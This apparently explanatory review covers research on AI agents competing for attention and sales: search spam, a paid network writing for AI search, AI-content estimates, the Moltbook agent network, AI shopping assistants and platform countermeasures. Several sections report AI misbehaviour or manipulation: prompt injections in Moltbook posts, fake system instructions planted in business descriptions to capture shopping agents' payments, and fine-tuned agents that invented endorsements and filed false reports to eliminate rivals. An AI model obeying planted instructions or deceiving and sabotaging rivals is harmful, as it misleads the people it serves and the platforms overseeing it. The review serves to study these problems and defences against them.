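Google made 11 substantial changes to its ranking during the year. Spam sites often vanished within two weeks of a change, and the most link-heavy pages in the results had fewer affiliate links after updates in September, February and April. Affiliate pages then slowly became more common again. Bevendorff and colleagues call the effect "mostly short-lived" but don't say how long it lasted after any single update. The second update came 22 weeks after the first, and the third came seven weeks later, so the recovery seems to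 have taken weeks or months. Even so, Google's results had somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start. The wording of the pages became more repetitive on all the search engines.

This is good evidence of a struggle between search engines and spammers, at least up to 2023. It is much weaker evidence of competition among the spammers. The researchers could not see whether one site changed because another had overtaken it. Most of the spam sites they identified had also stopped working by the end of the study, so some of the recovery may have come from new sites rather than old ones that adapted.

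### A paid network that writes for AI search

A spammer can influence a generative engine by publishing on a platform from which the engine already retrieves pages, without building a site or collecting links. *GEOHUNTER* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces a network that does this on three Chinese platforms. Baijiahao and 360kuai belong to the search companies Baidu and Qihoo 360, and the third, Bilibili, is a video site that also hosts articles.

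The researchers paid a GEO vendor for two articles promoting a company that did not exist. The accounts that published the articles, one on Bilibili and one on 360kuai, gave them a starting point. They then repeated four steps:

1. A language model reads the titles of an account's articles and picks out the names of possible clients.
2. The model keeps names that are distinctive and seem to be what the article is selling, and drops well-known brands.
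3. The software searches the platforms for these names and collects every account with one of them in a title.
4. It accepts an account that was active in 2025 or later and shows at least one sign of coordination. The signs are articles for two or more clients, a title that closely matches another account's, and a post about a client within a day of posts by two other accounts.

Each accepted account could then go through the first step as well. The search ended with 3,755 accounts. Tang and colleagues collected articles from 2,016 of them, set aside 31 genuine news outlets and analysed the remaining 1,985. They classified 466,357 of the roughly 733,000 articles from these accounts as paid placements.

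Nearly all of that is inference, because the researchers are certain only that the two articles they ordered were paid for. Only 11% of the placements name an identified client in the title. Software classified the others by title format, wording or the account's history, and a human checker agreed with 89% of a sample of 153 labels.

The rule for accepting accounts is harder to judge. In a sample of 72 accounts, the human checker confirmed 60 of the 65 that the rule had accepted. But the sample contained only seven ordinary accounts, and the rule had wrongly accepted five of them. An independent reviewer who wrote about two of the clients could meet the rule. Tang and colleagues also estimate that the search found only about two thirds of the accounts it could have reached on Bilibili.

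The evidence that many accounts worked together is stronger than the evidence about any one of them. For 98 of 175 smaller clients on Bilibili, accounts promoted the same client in the same weeks more often than chance would predict. Some pairs of accounts on different platforms repeatedly used the same titles, typically about half an hour apart. One title pattern, for a top ten of anti-wrinkle products, appeared 751 times across 215 accounts. The typical Bilibili account had nine followers, so the network depended on search engines and AI assistants to find its articles.

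#### How the articles changed

On the network's main Bilibili accounts, articles that rank or compare products rose from 16% of placements in 2024 to 57% in 2025, while Chinese AI assistants were adding web search. Most of the increase came from new accounts, rather than from older ones changing what they published. Among the 211 accounts with at least ten placements in both years, the median share of such articles rose only from 7% to 10%. The operators may have learned what works with the assistants and set up new accounts to publish it, or clients may have started ordering different articles.

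In March 2026, a national consumer-rights broadcast showed a GEO service getting AI assistants to recommend a made-up product within days. The share of placements with titles that promised a ranking fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while the share with titles phrased as a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. The number of accounts publishing placements each month did not fall.

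One bicycle brand's campaign kept using rankings until September, then switched tactics within days. Many of its new articles warned readers that rankings or AI answers were misleading, then gave the brand's supposedly true position. A regulator issued a bulletin on GEO marketing at about the same time, but Tang and colleagues could not establish a link.

#### What the AI answers cited

Tang and colleagues then put ten questions to nine generative engines, three times each in most cases. Nine of the questions asked for recommendations in a category that the network's articles target, such as liver pills or road bikes. In response, the engines cited 1,580 different pages that the researchers could retrieve. The network's share of these depends on what counts as a match:

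- A network account wrote 4.5% of the pages.
- The share rises to 7.2% with pages elsewhere whose title matches a network article for the same client, or whose byline names a network account.
- It rises to 20% with every page that mentions the client in question, including genuine news and reviews.

| Engine | Written by a network account | Including copies and bylines | Including any mention of the client |
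|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18% | 22% | 38% |
| Metaso | 5% | 8% | 25% |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 0% | 2% | 15% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 7% | 15% |
| Google AI Mode | 0% | 5% | 13% |
| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 3% | 13% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% |

The middle column is probably the most useful, because an article copied to another site still promotes the client. Removing genuine news outlets and accidental matches lowers the column's overall figure from 7.2% to 5.8%. Wenxin's share is high largely because 27% of its citations went to Baijiahao, Baidu's own platform. The ChatGPT and Gemini results come from older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash), so they may not apply to current versions.

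The researchers asked the questions that the network's articles were written to answer, so none of these figures measures the network's share of AI answers in general. They also don't show that the articles changed any answer. In a second test with 14 other clients, the engines named the client in 52% of answers and a leading brand from outside the network in 68%. Clients with more placements were not named more often.

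That last result does not prove that extra articles are useless. As in the Tullock contest, a client in a crowded category may need more articles just to keep up. To measure the effect, researchers would have to publish articles for a randomly chosen group of products and compare the answers with those for products left without them.

### How much content does AI make?

GEOHunter identified coordinated accounts but did not measure how many of their articles were AI-written. Estimates of AI-made content rely on detectors, human judgement or both. Platforms can make these estimates best because they can examine every upload.

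#### Music

The music service Deezer publishes some of the most detailed figures. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in October 2026, and that these made up more than half of all new tracks on peak days. The table gives earlier figures from ChannelNews' *AI Music Floods Streaming Platforms* and Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*. The last column is calculated from the other two.

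| Month | AI tracks per day | Share of new tracks | Other tracks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | about 91,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | about 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | about 95,000 |

People listen to very little of this music. AI tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, meaning someone had manipulated the play counts. If that rate still holds, genuine listening to AI tracks could be less than half a percent of all streams. But Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations, so these figures don't show how such tracks would do if they competed freely.

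AI tracks have reached many listeners on services other than Deezer. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one AI track in their playlists. That figure includes people with only a single AI track in a large collection. Deezer also licenses its AI-track detector to other companies, so it benefits when the problem looks large.

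#### Short video

A widely reported estimate for short video comes from Kapwing, a company that makes video creation tools (Southern, 2026, *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds*). For *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, Kapwing opened a new TikTok account and classed 294 of the first 500 videos (59%) as "AI slop". An earlier test on YouTube Shorts gave 104 out of 500 (21%).

Each figure comes from one new account. TikTok shows new accounts popular videos for a broad audience until it has data on their tastes, so longstanding users may see far more or far less AI content. The feed also adapts to the account's activity, so a few early videos can influence hundreds of later ones. Kapwing's definition is also broad. According to Net Influencer's *AI slop accounts for 59 percent of TikToks shown to new users*, it includes low-quality compilations of clips if the script and voiceover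 are clearly AI-made.

#### Professional posts and web pages

LinkedIn has published figures on its response to AI content but not on how much AI content is on the platform. Rogelberg reports that users clicked its "seems like AI slop" button more than a million times in two weeks, and that views of posts LinkedIn classed as slop had fallen by 40%. A click shows only that a user suspected slop, and the number of clicks depends on how many people noticed the button.

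The main outside estimate comes from Pangram, which sells AI detection (*AI Detector Chrome Extension*). Pangram analysed about a million posts that users of its Chrome extension saw while browsing in the spring and early summer of 2026. It classed 41% of LinkedIn posts longer than 250 words as fully AI-generated, and 30% of those between 50 and 250 words, according to The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*. On Reddit, the figures were 13% and 3%.

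Pangram claims that its detector wrongly flags only one human text in 10,000, according to PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows*. If so, false alarms hardly affect the LinkedIn estimate, but the detector also misses some AI text. Everyone in the sample had installed the extension and agreed to share data. In 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, Pangram's chief executive argues that this makes the estimate a lower bound, because such people tend to avoid AI content. But people may also install a detector because their feeds are full of AI content.

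*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) ran an open Pangram model on random samples of English-language web pages. In July 2026, 10% showed signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and they may differ from the rest.

In the Pew Research Center's study, the open model flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT existed, most of them presumably by mistake. That error rate is too small to explain the rise. The model agreed with Pangram's commercial detector on 96% of pages, but Pangram made both, so they may make the same mistakes.

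### Is AI content displacing other content, and are rivals adapting to each other?

There is strong evidence that AI content has increased. Deezer's counts and Pew's samples both rise steeply over time, and each was measured in much the same way throughout. Detector errors make the exact level uncertain but are unlikely to have created the trend. AI text is also more common where pages compete for customers. By early 2026, the open model flagged 9.4% of pages on .com addresses, compared with about 1% on .edu and .gov.

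AI content can make up a growing share of a platform without displacing other content. On Deezer, AI tracks nearly quadrupled while other tracks held steady at between 91,000 and 95,000 a day, though some of those may be AI-made tracks that the detector missed. On LinkedIn, many AI posts may come from people who would otherwise have written the posts themselves, so readers would still see posts from the same people.

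Attention is different because a feed can show only one video at a time. If 294 of the first 500 videos shown to a new TikTok account were AI slop, those places were unavailable to other videos. But without AI, they might have gone to equally poor videos made by people. To show that AI content displaces human work, researchers would need to compare human creators' view counts before and after AI content arrived, on a platform that does not exclude it from recommendations.

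The claim that rival agents are adapting to each other has the least support. Overture's records and the repricing cycles on Amazon do support it for bids and prices. The content data instead show spam sites and Google responding to each other, and the GEO network's articles changing after a broadcast and around the time of a regulator's bulletin. When the network's accounts posted in the same weeks, they were promoting the same client, so they were cooperating. It is also unclear how many of these publishers were using agents.

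To tell whether two humidifier sellers are adapting to each other, researchers would need every version of both listings and each listing's hourly position and clicks. They would also need to know when the platform changed its ranking function and whether a person or a program made each edit. Even then, both sellers might edit their listings on the same day because of a cold spell or a new language model, rather than in response to each other.

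A platform could separate these causes with an experiment. It could randomly swap the positions of two almost equally good listings for a few days and check whether sellers that lose their place edit sooner than sellers that keep it. If those edits then prompted rivals to edit their own listings, and the exchange continued, that would be direct evidence of an arms race. Platforms can already record edits, positions and clicks. To find out whether the race was wasteful, they would also need to know what each seller spent on it.

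## What changes when the audience is also made of AI agents?

Most of the agents described so far compete for people's attention. Software can read far more than people can, so an audience of agents might reward different things. On Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, agents read and vote on each other's posts. In online shops, AI assistants have begun choosing products for their owners.

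### How Moltbook works

Moltbook resembles the discussion site Reddit. Accounts post in topic communities ("submolts"), comment, and vote posts and comments up or down. Each account has a reputation score called karma. People may watch, but only agents are supposed to take part. The agents typically run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that works in the background on its owner's computer.

According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), once an owner installs the Moltbook add-on, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook about every half hour and works through it. It looks at the feed and may comment on a post or write one of its own. The agent earns nothing by taking part, though its owner may want publicity for a product or a cryptocurrency.

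The checklist strongly influences agents' behaviour. General advice to upvote good posts had no visible effect until Moltbook made upvoting an explicit step. Moltbook could change its audience's habits by editing a file, whereas a platform with human users can only encourage them to vote differently.

### How unequal is attention on Moltbook?

*Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) reports how unequally upvotes and posts were distributed in Moltbook's first 12 days. On the Gini scale, where 0 means equal shares and 1 means one party has everything, upvotes scored 0.992 and the number of posts scored 0.601. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites another study in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. But *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026), which counted comments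 and replies instead of votes, found that the top 10% of agents received only about half.

The two figures for votes nearly agree, since a Gini coefficient of 0.992 requires the top tenth to hold at least 98% of the total. Comments are more evenly spread, probably because agents comment on whatever is new. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that 86% of first contacts between agents began when one came across the other's new post. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, the median wait for a first comment was 55 seconds. Hou and Ji also count each commenter only once per recipient, which shrinks the lead of accounts that get many comments from the same agents.

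Votes are much rarer when the audience is made of AI agents. Over 40 days, 97.3% of comments received no upvotes. When almost all accounts have no votes, the Gini coefficient is close to 1, whatever the reason. If 95% of accounts have none, for example, it is at least 0.95. The extreme Gini figures may therefore mean that few agents vote, rather than that they all prefer the same posts.

The samples differ too. Price and colleagues collected 20,040 posts up to 8 February, but the public dataset that Li, Ma and colleagues used already held 122,438 by 4 February. The figure of 0.992 therefore comes from a small part of the platform.

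There was little real conversation on Moltbook. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) reports that 93.5% of comments received no reply in the first three and a half days. About a third of all messages were exact duplicates. Seven templates, two of which advertised a Trump-themed cryptocurrency, accounted for 16% of messages.

Some posts tried to manipulate other agents. Li cites an analysis that found that 2.6% of content contained prompt injections, which are commands placed in a text in the hope that an agent reading it will obey them. Li, Ma and colleagues sorted post titles into 150 subthemes, one of which was agents discussing sentience to gain karma. Human users might vote such posts down, but Moltbook's agents hardly ever did. Only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments received any downvotes.

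AI agents can read and write posts with little effort, but their reading did not keep up with their writing. In Holtz's early data, 95% of posts received a comment. Over 60 days, only 28% did, according to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026). Automated posts about crypto tokens account for some of the difference, and many of them were probably never meant to be read. In mid-February, agents wrote up to 148,897 posts a day while comments fell below 10,000.

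### Who was behind the accounts?

Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents within days of opening. The security firm Wiz then found that anyone could read and change the site's database, and confirmed this by editing a live post. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, only about 17,000 people owned the agents, and the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was a language model or a person with a script. Wiz warned that votes and karma from the time when the database was exposed might not be genuine. One account had a karma of 502,223 but only 18 followers. All of Holtz's data and part of Price and colleagues' data come from before Moltbook secured the database.

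Li used the timing of posts to try to separate autonomous agents from those that people were steering. An agent that follows a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while one that a person prompts should post irregularly. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed 15% as autonomous and 55% as human-influenced, and left the other 30% unclassified. None of the six viral topics Li traced, which included agents founding a religion, clearly began with an autonomous agent. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments.

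The timing test is rough because it would classify an agent that checks the site on schedule but posts only when it finds something interesting as human, and a person's scheduled advertising script as autonomous. Li's main check on the test was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Accounts that had posted irregularly came back first, which shows that their owners were paying attention, but not that the owners were writing the posts.

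These problems make Moltbook poor evidence about what autonomous agents like. It is also weak evidence of an arms race. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents shifted their content towards patterns that had won upvotes, as competitors in an arms race would. But most contributions received no votes, so most agents had little feedback to learn from.

### Which products do AI shoppers choose?

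Shopping is a better test because sellers have money at stake. Allouah and colleagues randomly varied the position, labels, price and rating of each product in a mock store, so they could estimate the effect of each. The table shows how likely a model is to choose a product after a single change, if it would otherwise choose that product 10% of the time. The last row is calculated from the paper's estimates.

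| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |

The shop's own endorsement swayed AI shoppers far more than a 10% price cut. A platform that awards such endorsements could therefore greatly influence these shoppers, even if they give its advertisements less weight. Advertising can still be worthwhile, because the position it buys usually matters more than the label marking the product as an ad. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to choose a product in the middle of the top row as the same product in the bottom right corner.

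The best position depended on the model. GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the left-hand column, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned towards the right. Similar preferences appeared when the models received a plain text list, so they did not come from how the page looked. Telling the models to ignore position did not remove these preferences.

The models also favored different products. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, compared with about 25% for the other two models. Some stapler brands were never chosen. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. A model update can therefore remove a seller's advantage even if no rival changes anything.

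Rewording one product's description raised its share by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The largest gain was 23.6 points, for a phone cover.

Allouah and colleagues told the models only to find a good product for a typical person. A shopper who gives an assistant more detail may get different results. When they told the models to put price first, the models became much more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label, but position still affected their choices.

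### When the fastest offer wins

The sellers in that store could not talk to the shopper, but *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market where they could. Each customer's assistant searched for a restaurant or a building contractor, asked businesses about prices and services, and received offers from the businesses' agents. A customer might want a particular dish at a place with outdoor seating and live music, and a meal that missed any requirement was worth nothing.

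The assistants strongly favoured whichever offer arrived first, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. They hardly ever accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality, though for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market it was only 4.5-fold. By contrast, the leading models showed little preference for businesses at the top of the search results.

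Taking the first offer does no harm if all the offers are equally good. If they aren't, a business could gain more by answering a second sooner than by improving its food. Businesses would then also compete for rank on response time, with no benefit to the customer. But the simulated businesses could not buy faster software or learn from lost sales, so the experiment shows an incentive to compete on speed but not whether businesses would act on it.

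Businesses could also use their own descriptions to try to manipulate the assistants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every tactic tested, including false awards, invented reviews and warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were much easier to fool. A business that planted fake system instructions in its description often received all of these models' payments.

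### A shortlist can leave shoppers worse off

Even an assistant without these flaws can lead people to worse purchases. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, model a market with three products: A is the best, B is in the middle and C is the worst. The model has four steps:

1. A platform chooses two of the products to host and earns a commission on their sales. The third product is sold elsewhere.
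2. Each seller sets one price for all shoppers.
3. Without AI, shoppers see only the two hosted products. With AI, all three are available, and the AI either shows each shopper the two that suit that person best or picks the best one for the shopper to approve.
4. Shoppers who compare two products give too much weight to whichever differs more in percentage terms, price or quality. In equilibrium, this is always price.

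Here is an invented example of how the shortlist can backfire. A shopper would get $100 of value from humidifier A, $80 from B and $40 from C. The price difference stands out, so the shopper counts only 60% of each humidifier's value when comparing them.

| Humidifier | True value | Price without AI | Price with a shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $50 | $46 |
| B | $80 | Not shown | $33 |
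| C | $40 | $15 | $14 |

Without AI, the shopper compares A with C. A seems to offer a gain of $10 ($60 minus $50) and C a gain of $9, so the shopper buys A and actually gains $50. With AI, the shortlist is A and B. A now seems to offer a gain of $14 and B a gain of $15, so the shopper buys B and actually gains $47. The AI ranked the products correctly and A became cheaper, yet the shopper is $3 worse off. Guo and colleagues call this the alignment paradox.

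#### When do the platform and shoppers gain?

The results for shoppers as a group depend on which products the platform hosts. For each use of AI, the table compares a platform that has it with one that hosts the same two products without it, in the cases where the model has an equilibrium.

| Platform hosts | AI makes a shortlist of two | AI picks one product |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | Shoppers gain, platform loses | Both can gain, both can lose, or only one gains |
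| A and B | One or both gain | Both lose, or only one gains |

When the platform hosts A and C, the shortlist introduces B as a closer rival to each of them. The prices of A and C fall, which helps shoppers as a group, even though the paradox affects some of them. The platform earns less commission on the cheaper products and nothing on sales of B.

When the platform hosts A and B, a shortlist can raise prices instead. Because the shoppers who spend least can now buy C, B may stop trying to win them and charge the others more. A then faces a less aggressive rival and can raise its price too. The platform's profit rises. Shoppers as a group can also gain if B's quality is close enough to C's, because some move up to A and others who used to buy nothing now buy C.

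Letting the AI choose removes the shopper's bias, but that bias had been keeping prices down, because sellers have to charge less when shoppers focus on price. An AI that gives quality its full weight reduces that pressure. If the platform hosts A and C, the platform and shoppers can both still gain, as long as the quality gap between A and C is wide and B is good enough to help shoppers without taking too much business from A.

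Once AI is available, no design earns the platform more than hosting A and B and letting the AI choose. Yet this can leave both the platform and shoppers worse off than they would be under the best arrangement without AI. A platform might have to accept that outcome if outside assistants already gave shoppers access to all three products.

The model assumes that the AI knows every shopper's preferences, ranks products accurately and ignores the platform's commission. The shopping agents in the mock store favored certain positions and labels, so they fell well short of that standard. Guo and colleagues' result therefore implies that better rankings alone would not guarantee better purchases.

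### When does competition between platforms help users?

A shopper's agent could also ask several platforms for a recommendation and compare the answers. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, ask when this is better than staying with one. In their model, each platform recommends a product whose true value lies between 0 and 1, and can freely exaggerate that value. The agent learns the true value only of the product its owner uses.

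If the agent keeps no record of past exaggeration, there is an equilibrium in which every platform claims the maximum value of 1. The claims are then useless, and the agent chooses at random. For example, if a user's original platform offers products worth 0.8 and three others offer products worth 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, consulting all four would get the user an average of 0.6. That is worse than using only the original platform, even though one of the new platforms is better.

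The agent can do better by recording how much each platform exaggerated and subtracting that amount from its next claim. Platforms don't have to become honest for this to work. They only have to exaggerate by a fairly steady amount. In the simplest version, where the agent remembers only the latest experience with each platform, the number of purchases that guarantees a benefit is

n / (G − d)

Here n is the number of platforms, G is the average gain the user would get if every claim were accurate, and d is an allowance for changes in how much the platforms exaggerate. With ten platforms, a gain of 0.1 and steady exaggeration, 100 purchases are enough. Twenty platforms would require 200, because each purchase tests only one platform. The formula provides no guarantee if G is no larger than d.

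Users may benefit well before this cautious limit. In one simulation, a clear gain appeared after 128 purchases, although the formula required 1,465. In a larger simulated market with 16 platforms that learned how much to exaggerate, users with such agents were worse off on average after 64 purchases but better off by 0.048 after 4,096, though about a third still did worse than on their original platform. Someone who bought one product a day would need more than 11 years to make 4,096 purchases, so agents may have to share their records to be useful for ordinary shopping.

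Zheng and colleagues also built a market from Amazon's data on musical instruments, which they divided among imaginary platforms. Keeping records again helped, but there was no clear gain over staying with one platform because the platforms' best offers were similar. The average gain became positive when the researchers used a different estimate of how much users valued each product. A user's agent probably helps most when platforms offer very different products and the user buys often enough to check the platforms' claims.

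### Does an agent that reads everything end the scarcity of attention?

Sellers would no longer need to compete for the first page of results if AI assistants could read and judge every listing, but the assistants of 2025 were not close to this. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from three to 100, the total benefit to restaurant customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better.

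Bansal and colleagues suggest that longer lists lead assistants to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose offers may then arrive first. When the market supplied only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Newer models may handle longer lists better, but nobody has repeated the experiment with them.

Even if an AI agent could read every listing perfectly, sellers would still compete for purchases, because a customer who wants one humidifier buys only one. Page views only ever mattered to sellers as a way to get that purchase. A shortlist of two products also has room for far fewer sellers than today's results pages.

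When AI assistants do the shopping, the kind of effort that wins sales could change. If an assistant judged products accurately, sellers could gain only by improving their products or cutting their prices, which would help shoppers. But if the assistant had a quirk, sellers might compete harder to exploit it than they do with human shoppers. People differ, so a trick that attracts some will put off others. If a million shoppers use the same model, however, a wording that appeals to it could win over most of them at once, and a rival's product could go unsold, like the staplers that no model chose.

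Whoever controls the shortlist would have much of the power that search engines and shopping sites have now. That might be the shop or the assistant's developer, and either could sell places on it.

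## What can a platform do to limit the damage?

A platform sets the rules that agents compete under, so it can change their behaviour without controlling the agents. A smoother ranking function can stop publishers from repeatedly overtaking each other in the rankings, and commissions or disclosure of winning bids can change what advertisers pay. When sellers keep prices high without an agreement, the platform can act even where competition law offers no remedy. It can also remove agents that break its rules, favour agents with a good record, or make posts and accounts more expensive. Agents adapt to all of these measures, so the important test of a measure is how well it works after they adapt.

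### Letting agents report each other

Rival agents already read each other's posts and have a reason to complain about cheating, so a platform could ask them to report it. Ye and Steinhardt tested this in July 2026 in their simulation of marketing agents competing for users' votes, which ran for 15 rounds with 16, 32 or 64 agents. The agents had to follow rules adapted from Meta's advertising standards, such as a ban on deceptive claims. An agent stopped earning once the platform removed it.

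Half the agents in each run were badly behaved. In some runs, their language model had been fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code, neither related to marketing. In others, they were prompted to win at all costs, and some of these prompts also encouraged them to misuse reports.

The fine-tuned agents made up product claims and customer endorsements. They also filed many false reports. In some of their written reasoning, they described reporting as a way to eliminate competitors, although nothing in their training had taught them this.

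When the platform removed every reported agent, it lost honest agents nearly as fast as dishonest ones. The same happened in a simulation of competing chatbots. But in a third simulation, where agents fished in a shared lake, the fine-tuned agents' reports were mostly accurate. Overfishing harms everyone else, so agents had a reason to report the ones that overfished. On a social feed, removing any rival frees up votes, so a false report can help the reporter as much as a true one.

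#### Making false reports costly

Before acting on a report, a platform can have a small language model check it. But each check costs money, and false reporters lose nothing by trying again. The platform could also remove any agent whose report fails the check, but that would punish honest mistakes as harshly as deliberate abuse.

Ye and Steinhardt therefore give each agent a reliability score:

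(2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

Here v is the number of an agent's reports that the check has confirmed, and f is the number that it has rejected. A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's score to a running total for the accused agent, and the platform checks the accused only when this total reaches 2/3. A single report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check, but reports from an agent with a poor record count for less.

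An agent could protect its score by mixing true reports with false ones. To prevent this, an improved version makes each false report count for more than the last. The first counts as k rejected reports, the second as 2k, the third as 3k, and so on. The table shows what happens to an agent that files equal numbers of true and false reports when k is 3.

| Reports so far | Simple score | Score with escalating penalties |
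|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 true, 1 false | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 5 true, 5 false | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 10 true, 10 false | 0.52 | 0.07 |

After five of each, the agent would need two reports to trigger a check under the simple score, but six with escalating penalties.

The next table shows how well each method separated rule-breakers from other agents in the marketing simulation. A score of 1 means the method did no better than removing agents at random.

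| Method | Fine-tuned agents | Told to win at all costs | Also encouraged to misuse reports | Explicitly told to misuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on every report | 1.33 | 1.97 | 1.14 | 0.91 |
| Check every report | 1.89 | 3.38 | 1.89 | 1.34 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 1.73 | 2.13 | 3.00 |
| Simple reliability score | 2.30 | 3.26 | 2.22 | 1.63 |
| Escalating penalties | 2.76 | 3.25 | 2.43 | 1.94 |

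Removing false reporters worked best against agents with explicit instructions to misuse reports, but in one of the chatbot tests it did worse than removing agents at random. Escalating penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of simulation and bad behaviour, so they are the safer choice for a platform that doesn't know which bad behaviour it will face. Ye and Steinhardt's best method wrongly removed half as many honest agents as acting on every report did, while catching the same share of rule-breakers.

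These results would be worse on a platform where most agents are honest, because a larger share of the removals would be mistakes. Suppose a method removes 60% of bad agents and 10% of honest ones. If half of 100 agents are bad, it removes 30 bad agents and five honest ones. If only five are bad, it removes three bad agents and nine or ten honest ones.

Agents could also evade the scores by opening new accounts. In the simulations, removed agents never came back. On a real platform, a removed agent's owner could open a new account with a fresh score of 2/3, or use each of a hundred accounts for a single false report. Reliability scores therefore work only if new accounts are hard to get.

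The checker is another weak point. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a skilled attacker could target it directly. Catalini, Hui and Wu warn more generally in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that using AI to verify AI can create false confidence, because models may share blind spots.

### Rewarding what sites deliver

Many misleading claims break no rule. For example, a website can invite questions on a subject it rarely answers well. *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes Delivery-Evidence Credit (DEC), which judges sites partly on their past results.

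The simulated market had 100 websites, each with a short profile written by its own agent. A user's agent read the profiles and decided which sites to query before seeing any of their documents. The simulation replayed real search requests over 60 days. Ten sites could rewrite their profiles, based only on their own past results.

Without DEC, the ten sites gained 49% more exposure, but the user's agent chose slightly worse sites. The profiles barely changed over the last 20 days, so the competition had settled with users worse off.

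DEC changes the selection in two ways:

1. **Credit.** If an earlier answer to a similar request cited a site, the platform attaches that request and the titles of the cited documents to the site's profile.
2. **Withhold.** If a site has rewritten its profile, and the user's agent has chosen it at least twice for similar requests without citing it, the platform takes away its place. It may give the place to a site with a past citation.

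For one request about the history of golf tourism in Spain, the user's agent first chose Academia.edu, which had rewritten its profile to attract research questions but had a record of not being cited for similar ones. DEC replaced it with The Guardian, which had supplied a useful article on golf courses in Spain.

In the table, selection quality runs from 0 to 100, and exposure counts the ten sites' citations per 100 requests, with earlier citations counting more.

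| Market | Selection quality | Exposure of the ten sites |
|---|---|---|
| No site rewrites its profile | 51.9 | 5.1 |
| Ten sites rewrite their profiles | 50.7 | 7.6 |
| The same, with Withhold | 50.9 | 7.1 |
| The same, with Credit | 52.1 | 6.4 |
| The same, with both (DEC) | 52.8 | 7.3 |

Most of the benefit came from credit, because taking a place from a poor site helps little unless the platform knows of a better site to give it to. DEC also changed what the sites wrote. By the end, the share of claims with no past results behind them was 44% lower than without DEC, because claims that a site could support now won it more requests.

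The ten sites kept 90% of their extra exposure in this run and about 83% and 63% in two repeats. Selection quality improved in both repeats. DEC worked less well when sites could rewrite their documents as well as their profiles. In that 30-day test, it raised selection quality from 50.9 to 52.0, still below the 52.6 measured when nobody rewrote anything, and the sites kept less than half of their extra exposure.

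DEC treats a citation as proof that a site delivered something useful. Agents that can win citations without improving their content could therefore build a good record. New sites, meanwhile, start with no record. The simulation had the same 100 sites throughout, so it could not measure how hard it would be for a good new site to get its first requests.

### Steering shoppers to cheaper sellers

A shopping platform can also make price cuts more profitable by giving more prominence to sellers that cut their prices. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, studied rules that show shoppers only the cheaper sellers, or favour sellers that have cut their prices in the past.

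For the two humidifier sellers, undercutting a shared price of $50 gained only $100 a day. If the shop shows only the cheapest humidifier, a seller that charges $49 gets all 100 buyers and earns $2,900 instead of $1,500. The discount factor needed to keep both at $50 then rises from one sixth to almost one half.

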